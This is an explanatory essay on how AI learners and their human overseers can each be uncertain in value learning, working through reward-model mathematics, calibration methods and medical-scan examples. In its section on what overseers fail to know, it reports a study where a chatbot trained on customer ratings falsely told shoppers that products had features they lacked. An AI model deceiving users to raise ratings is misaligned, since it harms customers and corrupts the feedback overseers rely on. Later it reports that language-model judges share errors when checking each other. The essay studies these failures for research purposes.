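# When neither the AI nor its overseer knows: separating the two kinds of ignorance in value learning

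## What it means for the learner or the overseer not to know

In value learning, an artificial intelligence system infers what people want from their behaviour, comparisons or instructions. Most work assumes that people already know the answer and the system only has to learn it from them, but sometimes they do not know. Suppose a program reads an X-ray scan and gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast, and the doctor in charge cannot tell from the scan either. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an ambiguous scan like this with one that has a clear answer, where the program cannot decide between two diagnoses. The program outputs 50% in both cases, but asking the doctor resolves the uncertainty only for the clear scan.

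Here, the learner is the AI system, and the overseer is the person or group whose choices, labels or decisions it learns from and answers to. Learner ignorance is uncertainty that would vanish if the learner knew everything the overseer could tell it. Overseer ignorance is the overseer's own uncertainty. When neither knows the right answer, as with the ambiguous scan, the ignorance is shared.

### From comparisons to scores

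Engineers let systems learn values because few people can write their values down. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task. The user instead gives feedback on outcomes, and a reward model learns from this feedback to score them. A second system then learns, by trial and error, to behave in ways that score highly. The scheme depends on their explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, which would include whether to put on a cast, because judging a bare "yes" takes as much knowledge as giving it.

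The feedback is usually a comparison. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer picked the better of two short segments of behaviour. With language models, the overseer picks between two answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes a reward model built from such pairs as the standard approach.

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, which the literature calls Boltzmann rationality or, for pairs, the Bradley-Terry model. If option A has score r(A) and option B has score r(B), then

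P(overseer picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(A) − r(B)])).

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably people pick the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the better one (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). When β is 1, people pick A 50% of the time if both options have the same score, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If overseers picked A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the reward model scores A about one point higher.

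Researchers justify the formula in more than one way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents a derivation in which every option has a hidden utility that the person perceives with a random error. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), each annotator is perfectly consistent but has their own bias, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. So a 73% share may come from one person who wavers or from a hundred people with firm views, 27 of whom differ from the rest.

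Neither derivation separately represents a person who does not yet know the answer. Standard methods also use a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of human feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). A question that every doctor can answer therefore gets the same β as one that no doctor can answer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) acknowledges that its own variant of the model assumes people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less true where they lack expertise. Suppose that doctors who cannot read the ambiguous scan split evenly between "cast" and "no cast". The fitted gap is then zero, so the reward model scores the two treatments as equally good, although one of them is probably a mistake.

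### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning has older terms for a similar distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the labels that remains even for a perfect model of the people who give them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

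A common formula splits the total between the two. Suppose that the learner entertains several candidate values p for the chance that a scan needs a cast, and that their average is p̄. With H for entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, the split is

H(p̄) = average of H(p) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p)].

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the bracket is the epistemic part. For the ambiguous scan, the ideal learner has one candidate, p = 0.5, so the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. For the clear scan, the learner gives equal weight to p = 0 and p = 1. The total is also one bit, but each candidate gives one answer probability 1, so all of it is epistemic.

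Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is even in this small example. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to exactly those two candidates. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal for researchers who measure it by how far the candidates disagree, but close to zero for those who measure it by how many candidates are left.

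Learner ignorance roughly corresponds to epistemic uncertainty and overseer ignorance to aleatoric uncertainty, but the overseer's ignorance may be reducible too. If a doctor cannot read a scan, a thousand more labels from that doctor will only show more precisely how often the doctor chooses each label. A second image from another angle, or two weeks of watching how the bone heals, could remove uncertainty that had looked random.

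In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's account, whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting, and an extra measurement for each case can separate two groups that used to overlap. Kirchhof and colleagues find the same in conversation, where uncertainty about an ambiguous request counts as aleatoric until the system may ask a clarifying question. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replaces the question of whether uncertainty is reducible with the question of which resource would reduce it, and supports this change with a small experiment. Even with 20,000 training examples, neural networks with only one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the actual randomness justified. An analyst might have attributed the excess to noise in the data, but wider networks removed it.

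*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives the cleanest demonstration. All the training labels come from one place, where they are fair coin flips that carry no information about a certain hidden fact. The learner has to predict the label in another place, where it equals that fact. More labels from the first place don't help, however many there are, but a single label from the second removes all the uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a different source of data removes. Much of an overseer's ignorance resembles the second part, since more labels from the same doctor won't reduce it but a blood test might resolve it. Some of the overseer's ignorance will be aleatoric in the strict sense, since chance may decide how a particular bone heals.

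Some researchers would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" altogether, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes that case. Others reply that the terms work well once one states what is allowed to change. That reply seems good enough for value learning, provided one says each time whether the new information would come from more answers by the same overseer or from somewhere else.

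An overseer can also be ignorant and perfectly consistent, so low aleatoric uncertainty doesn't prove that the overseer knows the relevant facts. If a doctor has never heard of a drug's side effect and recommends the drug every time, the labels show no spread.

### Four cases and a first response to each

Each party may know or not know, which gives four cases.

| Who knows the right answer | Example | Response at first sight |
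|---|---|---|
| Both | A plain fracture of a familiar kind | Act |
| Only the overseer | A plain fracture of a kind new to the program | Ask, or hand the decision to the overseer |
| Only the learner | The program has earlier scans that the doctor has not seen | Tell the overseer, who then decides |
| Neither | A scan that neither of them can read | Gather facts, wait, seek another opinion, or decline to advise |

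Assistance games typically model the case in which only the overseer knows. In these models, a human and a machine share one goal that the machine does not know at the start. It is also possible that only the learner knows, even though it is the one being taught, because an overseer can want an outcome without knowing every fact that bears on it. For example, the program has learned that the doctor wants the bone to heal, and it also has a fact about the bone that the doctor lacks.

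Practical advice often doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends cautious behaviour or human review wherever preferences are uncertain and the stakes are high. In its example, a program that manages a computer network proposes a new traffic route without being sure that the operator would approve. The textbook says the program should explain the trade-off and ask for confirmation. This is sound if the operator can judge the trade-off, but an operator who doesn't know what the new route will do can still click "confirm", and then the review adds no information. To choose well, the learner would have to know which case it is in, and it cannot tell from ordinary training data, which has only one label per question.

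### What an overseer can fail to know

An overseer may lack the present facts. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers simulated by a large language model. The chatbot, as learner, could see a full table of each product's features, which was hidden from the customer, as overseer. After training on the customer's rating at the end of the chat, one chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer had asked for, although neither did. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, on a scale where no purchase counts as 0 and a purchase that misses the customer's requirement counts as −1. Training on the customer's ratings rewarded the chatbot for keeping the customer uninformed.

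An overseer may also know every present fact and still not foresee the consequences. A doctor can have the scan, the patient's age and the blood values without knowing whether the bone will set straight. Liang and colleagues argue that human feedback normally has this problem, because a rating given on the spot includes a forecast based on what the rater believes at that moment. Their remedy is to show raters a simulated outcome before they rate.

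Finally, people may not know their own values. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone who tries out different ways to organise a desk. A robot that assumes the most frequent layout is the favourite will draw the wrong conclusion if the person is still experimenting. They also prove that, in a simple model where the person always picks what has gone best so far and the robot always repeats the person's most frequent pick, the two can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

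*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer who samples several genres of film before settling on thrillers. One of the paper's models changes the noisy-choice formula so that the probability of a choice grows with the person's current estimate of its value, which approaches the true value over time. The parameter β still covers imperfect choice given the estimate, while the gap between the estimate and the true value measures what the person has not yet learned about themselves. The model assumes that the person already has a settled preference to discover. This is plausible for films, but less clear for a patient who has never had to weigh pain against mobility and may not have a preference before thinking about it.

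Indifference and disagreement can produce the same split votes as ignorance. A doctor choosing between two brands of the same painkiller may be indifferent, and no further fact would make the choice matter. Of ten patients with the same bad knee, five may want surgery so that they can hike again and five may refuse it because they dread the hospital, and all ten may be quite sure. Some datasets record such splits. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, uses several judgements of each comparison to form a "soft" label, so that an even split becomes 0.5 instead of a win for one side. But the label is 0.5 for the painkillers, the knees and the unreadable scan alike, though only the scan is a case of ignorance. More information would not help with the painkillers and might help a great deal with the scan, while for the knees the open question is whose wishes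 should count.

### An operation that nobody can undo

A single example with numbers makes it possible to compare the responses. An assistant advises a doctor on an operation that is irreversible. The assistant is the learner and the doctor is the overseer. The operation is worth +10 to the patient with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and not operating is worth 0. On present knowledge, then, operating is worth

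0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Since 2 is more than 0, the operation would be chosen if the decision had to be made now, without learning more. Any of the three kinds of overseer ignorance could explain the 0.4. The doctor may lack a test result, may be unable to predict the recovery, or may be advising a patient who does not know how they would feel about living with the outcome.

In the noisy-choice model with β at 1, a doctor who compares the expected values of operating and not operating recommends this operation about 88% of the time. The doctor would recommend a harmless treatment that is certain to be worth 2 exactly as often. A reward model trained only on these recommendations gives both treatments the same score, although the operation carries a 40% chance of lasting harm.

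## Why one answer per question cannot separate the two

The formula that splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts starts from a set of candidate probabilities. A learner that sees one label per question can estimate only the average of that set, and very different sets can have the same average.

Ahdritz and colleagues take the candidates from real cases. They group all the scans for which the program outputs the same prediction, such as 50%. Each scan in the group has its own label distribution, the shares of all doctors who would answer "cast" and "no cast", and these distributions are the candidates. The formula's aleatoric part is the average uncertainty within the distributions. It measures how divided doctors are over a typical scan, so it is the doctors' part. The epistemic part, the spread between the distributions, is the learner's part. It is above zero whenever the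 program gives the same prediction to scans with different label distributions.

### One label against two

Two groups of scans can both get a 50% prediction for different reasons. In the ambiguous group, doctors split evenly over every scan. In the clear group, half of the scans plainly need a cast and half plainly do not, but the program cannot tell which are which. If each scan appears only once and is labeled by one doctor, about half of the labels in either group will be "cast", and the two groups would look the same even with a million labels.

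A second, independent label for each scan makes the difference obvious. The two doctors never disagree in the clear group, but they disagree half the time in the ambiguous group, where the four possible pairs of answers are equally common.

Many real groups will lie in between. Suppose 90% of doctors in a mixed group would answer "cast" for half of the scans, and 10% would for the other half. The average share answering "cast" is still 50%. If a share p of doctors would answer "cast" for a scan, two independent doctors disagree with probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 for both halves of the scans, where p is 0.9 or 0.1.

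The same expression is a standard measure of uncertainty, the Brier or squared-error measure. It is the squared error, summed over the two answers, that a forecaster who knows p exactly should still expect. (Ahdritz and colleagues use twice this value, so a fair coin scores 1.) For the mixed group as a whole, the total is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, of which 0.18 comes from the doctors and 0.32 from the learner.

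| Group (all predicted at 50%) | Both say "cast" | Both say "no cast" | Doctors disagree | Doctors' part | Learner's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 41% | 41% | 18% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Clear | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |

Entropy, measured in bits, splits the uncertainty in a similar way. The total for the mixed group is 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.469 bits, which leaves 0.531 bits for the learner. The doctors' share is therefore 47% in bits but 36% on the squared-error measure, so anyone reporting the overseer's share of the uncertainty should name the measure.

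### Why a better loss function does not help

One might hope to train the learner to report its own ignorance. It could output a whole mixture, such as "half of these scans at 0.9 and half at 0.1", and training could penalise reports that fit the labels badly. If the average share of "cast" labels is p̄, the expected penalty for a report Q is

p̄ × penalty(Q, "cast") + (1 − p̄) × penalty(Q, "no cast").

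This expression no longer contains the label distributions of the individual scans. Since p̄ is 0.5 in all three groups, any report that minimises the penalty for the ambiguous group also minimises it for the clear group. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) gives a general negative result for both classification and numerical prediction. Ordinary loss functions can reward honest probabilities, but no loss function seems to do the same for a learner's uncertainty about those probabilities.

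Using the same label twice doesn't help either. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) analyzes a model that is built to learn from two labels per case but receives two copies of one label. The copies always agree, so ambiguous scans look exactly like clear ones. The model's measure of its own ignorance then equals the total uncertainty.

Tests that use a single label per case cannot separate the two kinds of ignorance either. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes checking that, among all cases with the same reported mixture, the share of positive labels equals the mixture's mean. This is stricter than the usual check because it catches a model whose errors at high and low reported spread cancel out. But a program that reported the clear group's mixture for the ambiguous scans and the ambiguous group's mixture for the clear ones would still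 pass, since every mean is 50%. Hoarau proves that when a model passes, its reported spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean.

One answer per question can separate the two kinds of ignorance only if we assume something about the labels in advance. If doctors' opinions change only gradually from one scan to a similar one, then labels on neighbouring scans can stand in for a second opinion. Bayesian models and ensembles (sets of separately trained networks) rely on roughly this kind of assumption, but they can fail without warning. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) fitted several such methods to an artificial problem with a single numerical input and a large training set. In one region, the true probabilities changed too quickly for the models to fit. An ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier, a common Bayesian method, both gave wrong probabilities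 there and reported little uncertainty.

### Higher-order calibration

A program is calibrated in the ordinary sense if, among scans with a 50% prediction, half get the label "cast". All three groups in the table meet this standard. Ahdritz and colleagues define a stricter standard, higher-order calibration, in which the program outputs a mixture of label distributions for each scan. That mixture must match the real mixture of label distributions across all the scans that receive the same output.

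If a program meets this standard, its estimate of the aleatoric part is guaranteed to equal the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over all scans that get the same output. Its estimate of the epistemic part is guaranteed to equal the average divergence of those scans' true label distributions from their mean. The proof assumes nothing about how doctors' answers depend on the scan. However, the guarantee covers only averages, so a group whose aleatoric part is correctly estimated at 0.18 may still include some scans that every doctor can read and others that none can.

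Nobody can observe a whole label distribution, so the method uses k-snapshots, which are k independent labels for the same case. An engineer first trains an ordinary program on single labels and groups the scans by its prediction, for example putting all those between 0.60 and 0.65 together. The engineer then samples scans from each group, collects k labels for each sampled scan, and computes the share of "cast" in each snapshot. The list of these shares becomes the program's new output for the group. By the paper's bound, with two possible answers and two labels per scan, the engineer needs about 1,000 scans per group to estimate the distribution of snapshots to within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence.

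Two labels are enough for the squared-error measure because 2p(1 − p) equals 2p − 2p², whose average depends only on the averages of p and p². The share of "cast" labels estimates the average of p, and the share of pairs in which both doctors answer "cast" estimates the average of p². For the mixed group, this gives 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.18.

Entropy contains a logarithm, so these two averages do not determine it. Take another group in which 32% of the scans plainly need a cast, 32% plainly do not, and doctors split evenly over the remaining 36%. Two doctors disagree on 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 of these scans, exactly as in the mixed group, but the doctors' part is 0.36 bits instead of 0.469. Three labels per scan would not distinguish the two groups either. Four would, because all four doctors agree on 65.6% of the scans in the mixed group and on 68.5% in the new one. The difference matters in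 practice because only the new group contains scans on which a doctor's answer is no more informative than a coin toss.

Calibration on larger snapshots therefore gets closer to full higher-order calibration, but slowly. With two possible answers, Ahdritz and colleagues bound the gap between k-label calibration and the full version by 1/√k, so it takes 100 labels per scan to bring the bound down to 0.1.

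They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with each photograph labeled by at least 50 people. They trained a network on 45,000 other images with one label each, calibrated it on half of CIFAR-10H and tested it on the rest. Its estimates of aleatoric entropy became more accurate as the snapshots grew, with a clear gain beyond two labels. The images with the highest epistemic share were mostly easy for people but unusual, such as objects at odd angles or in tight crops. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly of poor quality, but a few, including one of a cat in a person's arms, looked clear and had still divided the annotators.

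Extra labels for the same case should shrink the learner's (epistemic) part of the uncertainty and leave the overseers' (aleatoric) part unchanged. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this with 500 weighted three-sided dice with known probabilities. A language model predicted the rolls from short descriptions of the dice, and a small statistical model combined its predictions with up to ten actual rolls of each die. As rolls were added, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

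The language model's stated confidence was no substitute. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 90.9 for dice the model had no information about and 14.8 for dice whose descriptions let the model predict the rolls almost perfectly.

Lail also tried the split on 3,113 real sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Collecting labels where estimated ignorance was highest removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for collecting them where total uncertainty was highest. A much simpler rule, choosing the items with the fewest labels so far, removed 14.3. The split was clearly more useful than total uncertainty, but this test doesn't show that benefiting from it requires an elaborate model.

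### Pair prediction

Johnson and colleagues use two labels differently. They train a model to predict one expert's answer, and then a second expert's answer after seeing the first. They compare the model to a student who peeks at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know what the experts would say.

Before seeing any label, the model gives a 50% chance of "cast" in each of the three groups of scans. Suppose one doctor then answers "cast". In the ambiguous group, the chance that the next doctor agrees is still 50%, because each doctor is equally likely to give either answer. In the clear group, it rises to 100%. In the mixed group, it rises to 0.41 / 0.5 = 82%, because the label makes it likely that this is one of the scans on which 90% of doctors favour a cast.

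Multiplying the original 50% by the rise gives the variance of the doctors' shares within the group. For the mixed group, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The answer "no cast" has the same variance, and the two add up to the learner's 0.32. Johnson and colleagues prove the general result that a model's predictions about pairs are calibrated if and only if its estimates of how far the true label probabilities vary around its own are also calibrated.

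The method needs paired labels only during training. Afterwards, the model can treat its own answer as if an expert had given it and check whether the probability of that answer goes up. The confidence score is the probability before this step divided by the probability after it. It is 1 for the ambiguous group, 0.61 for the mixed group and 0.5 for the clear group. One minus this score is an upper limit on how often the model gives an answer that no expert would give. In the clear group that limit is 50%, and a program that always answers "cast" would indeed contradict every doctor on half of the scans.

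On CIFAR-10H, their better pair model predicted an average squared gap of 0.054 between its probabilities and the annotators', and the actual gap was 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks predicted 0.014, but its actual gap was 0.053. The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each image. The pair model's prediction rose to 0.153, and its actual gap was 0.150. The ensemble still predicted 0.014, but its actual gap grew to 0.148.

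In a further experiment, a small language model learned to answer requests for facts about particular digits of π. Each request had many possible true answers, such as the digit's name, its spelling or whether it is even, so a low probability for one answer could mean either that the model did not know the digit or that there were many ways to respond. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the confidence score was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.094 for a statement that spelled out "seven", close to the one-half and one-tenth expected from pure guessing. Filtering answers by this score left fewer false statements than the other filters did. However, some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers scored around 10,000.

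The last experiment tested the choice of actions in a simulated grid world, where experts walked to a goal and could take a short cut across a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe and avoided it. The model learned from pairs of expert routes but could see the unsafe patch only half of the time. When the patch was hidden, plain imitation would have sent the model across the lake at random. With a filter on the confidence score, the model kept to routes that avoided the lake.

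This success depended on the experts knowing where the unsafe patch was. If they had not known, they too would have crossed at random, and seeing one expert's route would not have helped the model predict another's. The confidence score would have been 1, and the model would have crossed. Pair prediction measures how much less the learner knows than its overseers, so a high score means only that the learner can imitate them well.

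### What the doctors see and the classifier does not

The learner's ignorance can also come from information it never receives. Doctors usually have a patient's age, symptoms and history as well as the image. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) study a program that has to predict from the image alone how much the doctors will disagree.

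"Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions" compares two ways to predict how much doctors will disagree. One trains a classifier to predict the distribution of the doctors' labels, then calculates the disagreement from its output. The other, direct uncertainty prediction, trains a model on the disagreement itself. The paper proves that, on average, the classifier method overstates disagreement and the direct method gets it right.

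For two possible answers, the proof takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of doctors who would answer "cast" after seeing the full record, and let m be the average of p over all patients whose scans look the same to the program. An ideal classifier outputs m, and the disagreement calculated from its output is

2m(1 − m) = 2m − 2m².

The disagreement that actually occurs among these patients is the average of 2p(1 − p), which is

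2m − 2 × (average of p²).

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

2 × (average of p² − m²) = 2 × variance of p.

The classifier therefore overstates the disagreement by exactly the variance in each answer's probability that comes from information it lacks, summed over all possible answers. If we measure disagreement with entropy or another concave function, the classifier still overstates it, because the uncertainty of an average is never less than the average uncertainty.

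Suppose that two patients have identical scans, but one is old and has brittle bones. Among doctors who know this, 90% would put a cast on the older patient and only 10% on the younger one. The classifier sees only the scans and outputs 50% for both, which implies that two doctors judging the same patient will disagree 50% of the time, but they actually disagree 18% of the time. The difference is 0.32, which is twice the variance of p (0.16) and matches both the learner's share in the decomposition and the result from pair prediction.

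The proof holds no matter why the program fails to tell the patients apart. Its network may be too small, it may have seen too few scans, or its input may lack the patient's age. Paired labels show how much the program doesn't know, but not which of these causes to fix.

An artificial example in the same paper shows how badly the classifier method can do. The data come in equal numbers from two overlapping bell curves, centred at −1 and +1, and each point's label depends on its position. The program receives only the point's distance from zero, not its sign. At a distance of 1.1, the true label probabilities are almost exactly 0.9 and 0.1, as in the mixed group. Two labels would disagree only about 0.5% of the time at a distance of 3, and half of the time at zero. The classifier outputs 50% everywhere, so it predicts the same disagreement at all three distances. Direct prediction recovers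 the correct value at each.

When Raghu and colleagues trained networks on more complicated mixtures, the direct method was better than the classifier method at picking out cases with high disagreement. They measured how often each method ranked a random high-disagreement case above a random low-disagreement one. With four bell curves in ten dimensions, the direct method did so 63.4% of the time and the classifier method 56.0%. On blurred photographs of house numbers, the rates were 88.0% and 75.8%. The program's input there included everything that determined the labels, so the theorem cannot explain the gap, and the direct method seems to have some further advantage. It also did better on retinal photographs that doctors had graded.

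Direct prediction still needs more than one label per case, because its training target is whether doctors disagreed about the case. Even with two labels, the measured rate depends on how disagreement is counted. Raghu and colleagues define disagreement as the chance that two random draws from the collected labels differ, which allows the same label to be drawn twice. With two labels per scan, this gives half the true rate on average, or 0.09 for the mixed group, while comparing one doctor's label with the other's gives the full 0.18.

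### When labels are not independent

All of these methods assume that the labels for a case are independent, meaning that once the case is fixed, one doctor's answer carries no information about another's. The methods rely heavily on this assumption, which fails easily.

Suppose that every scan in a group is a toss-up, but the second doctor can see the first doctor's label. The second doctor repeats that label in 64% of cases and answers independently in the rest, so the two disagree on 0.36 × 0.5 = 18% of the scans. These labels look exactly like those of the mixed group, so the formula assigns 0.32 to the learner, although all of the uncertainty is the doctors'. The learner would wrongly conclude that asking a doctor would help.

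Asking the same doctor twice can mislead in a similar way. If half of the doctors firmly favour a cast and half firmly oppose it, each doctor gives the same answer both times, and the disagreement between doctors looks like ignorance on the learner's side. The two labels should therefore come from different people chosen at random. But as Lail points out, one label per person cannot separate a person's own inconsistency from real disagreement between people. That requires some pairs of labels from the same person and some from different people. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. If these were yes-or-no readings, then on the squared-error measure 0.20 came from radiologists' own inconsistency and only 0.05 from lasting differences between them.

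The most serious failure occurs when labellers all make the same mistake. If every doctor learned from a textbook that misdescribes a certain fracture, their labels for it have no spread, and the epistemic part is also zero for a learner that predicts those labels perfectly. The formula then gives zero uncertainty, even though neither the doctors nor the learner knows the right answer.

Labellers may not notice such mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analyses labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators made more errors on ambiguous items, measured against a shared consensus, yet were less likely to regard their own labels on those items as wrong (odds ratio 0.68). Asking people whether they are sure may therefore miss the items where they share the same confusion.

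How often two judges make the same mistake depends on their error rates and on the correlation between their errors. If each is wrong about a false claim with probability e, and the correlation is ρ, both accept it with probability

e² + ρ × e(1 − e).

If each judge has an error rate e of 10% and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 3.7%. With perfect correlation it reaches 10%, so the second judge adds nothing.

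*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the general form of this equation to study language models that check one another. Fifteen models judged the same claims from five datasets. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and in the worst case 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different developers' families did little to reduce shared errors. With one way of reading the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another way shared errors rose slightly.

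Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models about each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two judges accept both statements, they share at least one error. One could question doctors the same way, by asking on separate occasions whether a bone needs a cast and whether it would heal properly without one. But judges who accept the false statement and reject the true one contradict neither themselves nor each other. Detecting their mistake requires evidence beyond the labels, such as a later image of how the bone has healed.

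## Estimating both kinds of ignorance in reward models

Unlike a shared mistake, labelers' doubt can show up in their labels, but the usual way of collecting preferences and turning them into scores hides most of that doubt.

### What a 50% preference records

Overseers can split evenly between two options because they are indifferent, are guessing or firmly disagree, and in each case the difference between the reward model's scores is zero. A model that has seen nothing similar in training also predicts about 50%, because both options still have roughly the same starting score.

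Less even splits shrink the gap too. If four out of five annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points. If an engineer first reduces the five votes to the majority label "A", training keeps pushing the gap up. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* confirms that models trained on vote shares have smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels. The smaller gap preserves the disagreement, but it could equally result from a slight advantage of A that any annotator sometimes misses.

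*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early project, let annotators pick one of two clips, call them equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers entered ties as 50–50 and left out the pairs that annotators could not compare. This kept bad labels out of the training data, but it also discarded the most direct evidence of overseer ignorance.

The standard format today does not allow such an answer. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes the usual training set as a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Some recent studies of expert judgement do record ties. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with proposals derived from published papers. When they judged which proposal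 was more exciting, 18 of 60 comparisons ended in ties.

A tie can mean either "equally good" or "I cannot tell". In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rank proposals in sets of three, with ties allowed, and to report weak, medium or strong confidence in their feedback on each set. The confidence ratings distinguish confident ties from unsure ones.

### Ensembles and confidence bounds

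To estimate learner ignorance, engineers often train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points. The models' scores should be close where the training data determine the score and spread out elsewhere. If r is the average score for an option and u is the standard deviation across the ensemble, the confidence bounds are r − c·u and r + c·u, where a larger c gives wider, more cautious bounds.

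Suppose five models score the operation from the earlier example at 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and all of them score not operating at 0. The average for operating is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71. With c at 1, the bounds are 1.29 and 2.71, and the noisy-choice formula converts these to a 78% to 94% chance that a doctor recommends the operation. More recommendations from the same doctors would narrow this range towards the true 88%. The 40% chance of lasting harm would not change, because the ensemble measures only what the learner does not know about the doctors' recommendations.

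Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so one model may score two options at 2 and 0 while another scores them at 12 and 10. The models agree on how the options compare, but their different scores make the ensemble look very uncertain. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps the scores in each pair centred on zero. A second penalty keeps each model close to its own random starting point so that the ensemble stays diverse.

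A cheaper method needs only one model. It takes the list of numbers z with which a language model represents an answer, computes the score as a weighted sum of them, and estimates how uncertain the weights are. The uncertainty of a score is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where the matrix H adds up (z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ over all training pairs, plus a constant term. Swapping A and B does not change this product. In this version, which drops some weights to save computation, u therefore depends on which pairs the annotators compared and not on what they answered. A thousand comparisons that annotators decided by tossing a coin would reduce u as much as a thousand unanimous ones. That is reasonable for learner ignorance, since in both cases the learner has found out how annotators respond. But a low u is no sign that the annotators knew the answer.

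*RewardUQ* compares four methods: this one, an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters inside the model, and a single model that randomly switches off some of its units. The researchers started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from related models already trained as reward models. They used three training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested the methods on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Their main score credits correct predictions where the two options' bounds do not overlap and deducts for wrong ones.

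The single-model method with a weighted sum did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one training set. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen improved considerably when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

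In the two model sizes tested for calibration, the error of the probability bounds was below 0.01. But the measure penalises only bounds that exclude the actual frequency, so even bounds of 0% and 100% would score perfectly. The comparison also does not test whether a system trained with these estimates behaves better.

### A mean and a variance for each answer

Estimating the overseer's ignorance requires repeated labels for the same pair. The simplest way to use them is as soft labels, but these are coarse if only a few people answer. With four annotators, a pair that is a perfect toss-up still gets a unanimous vote one time in eight.

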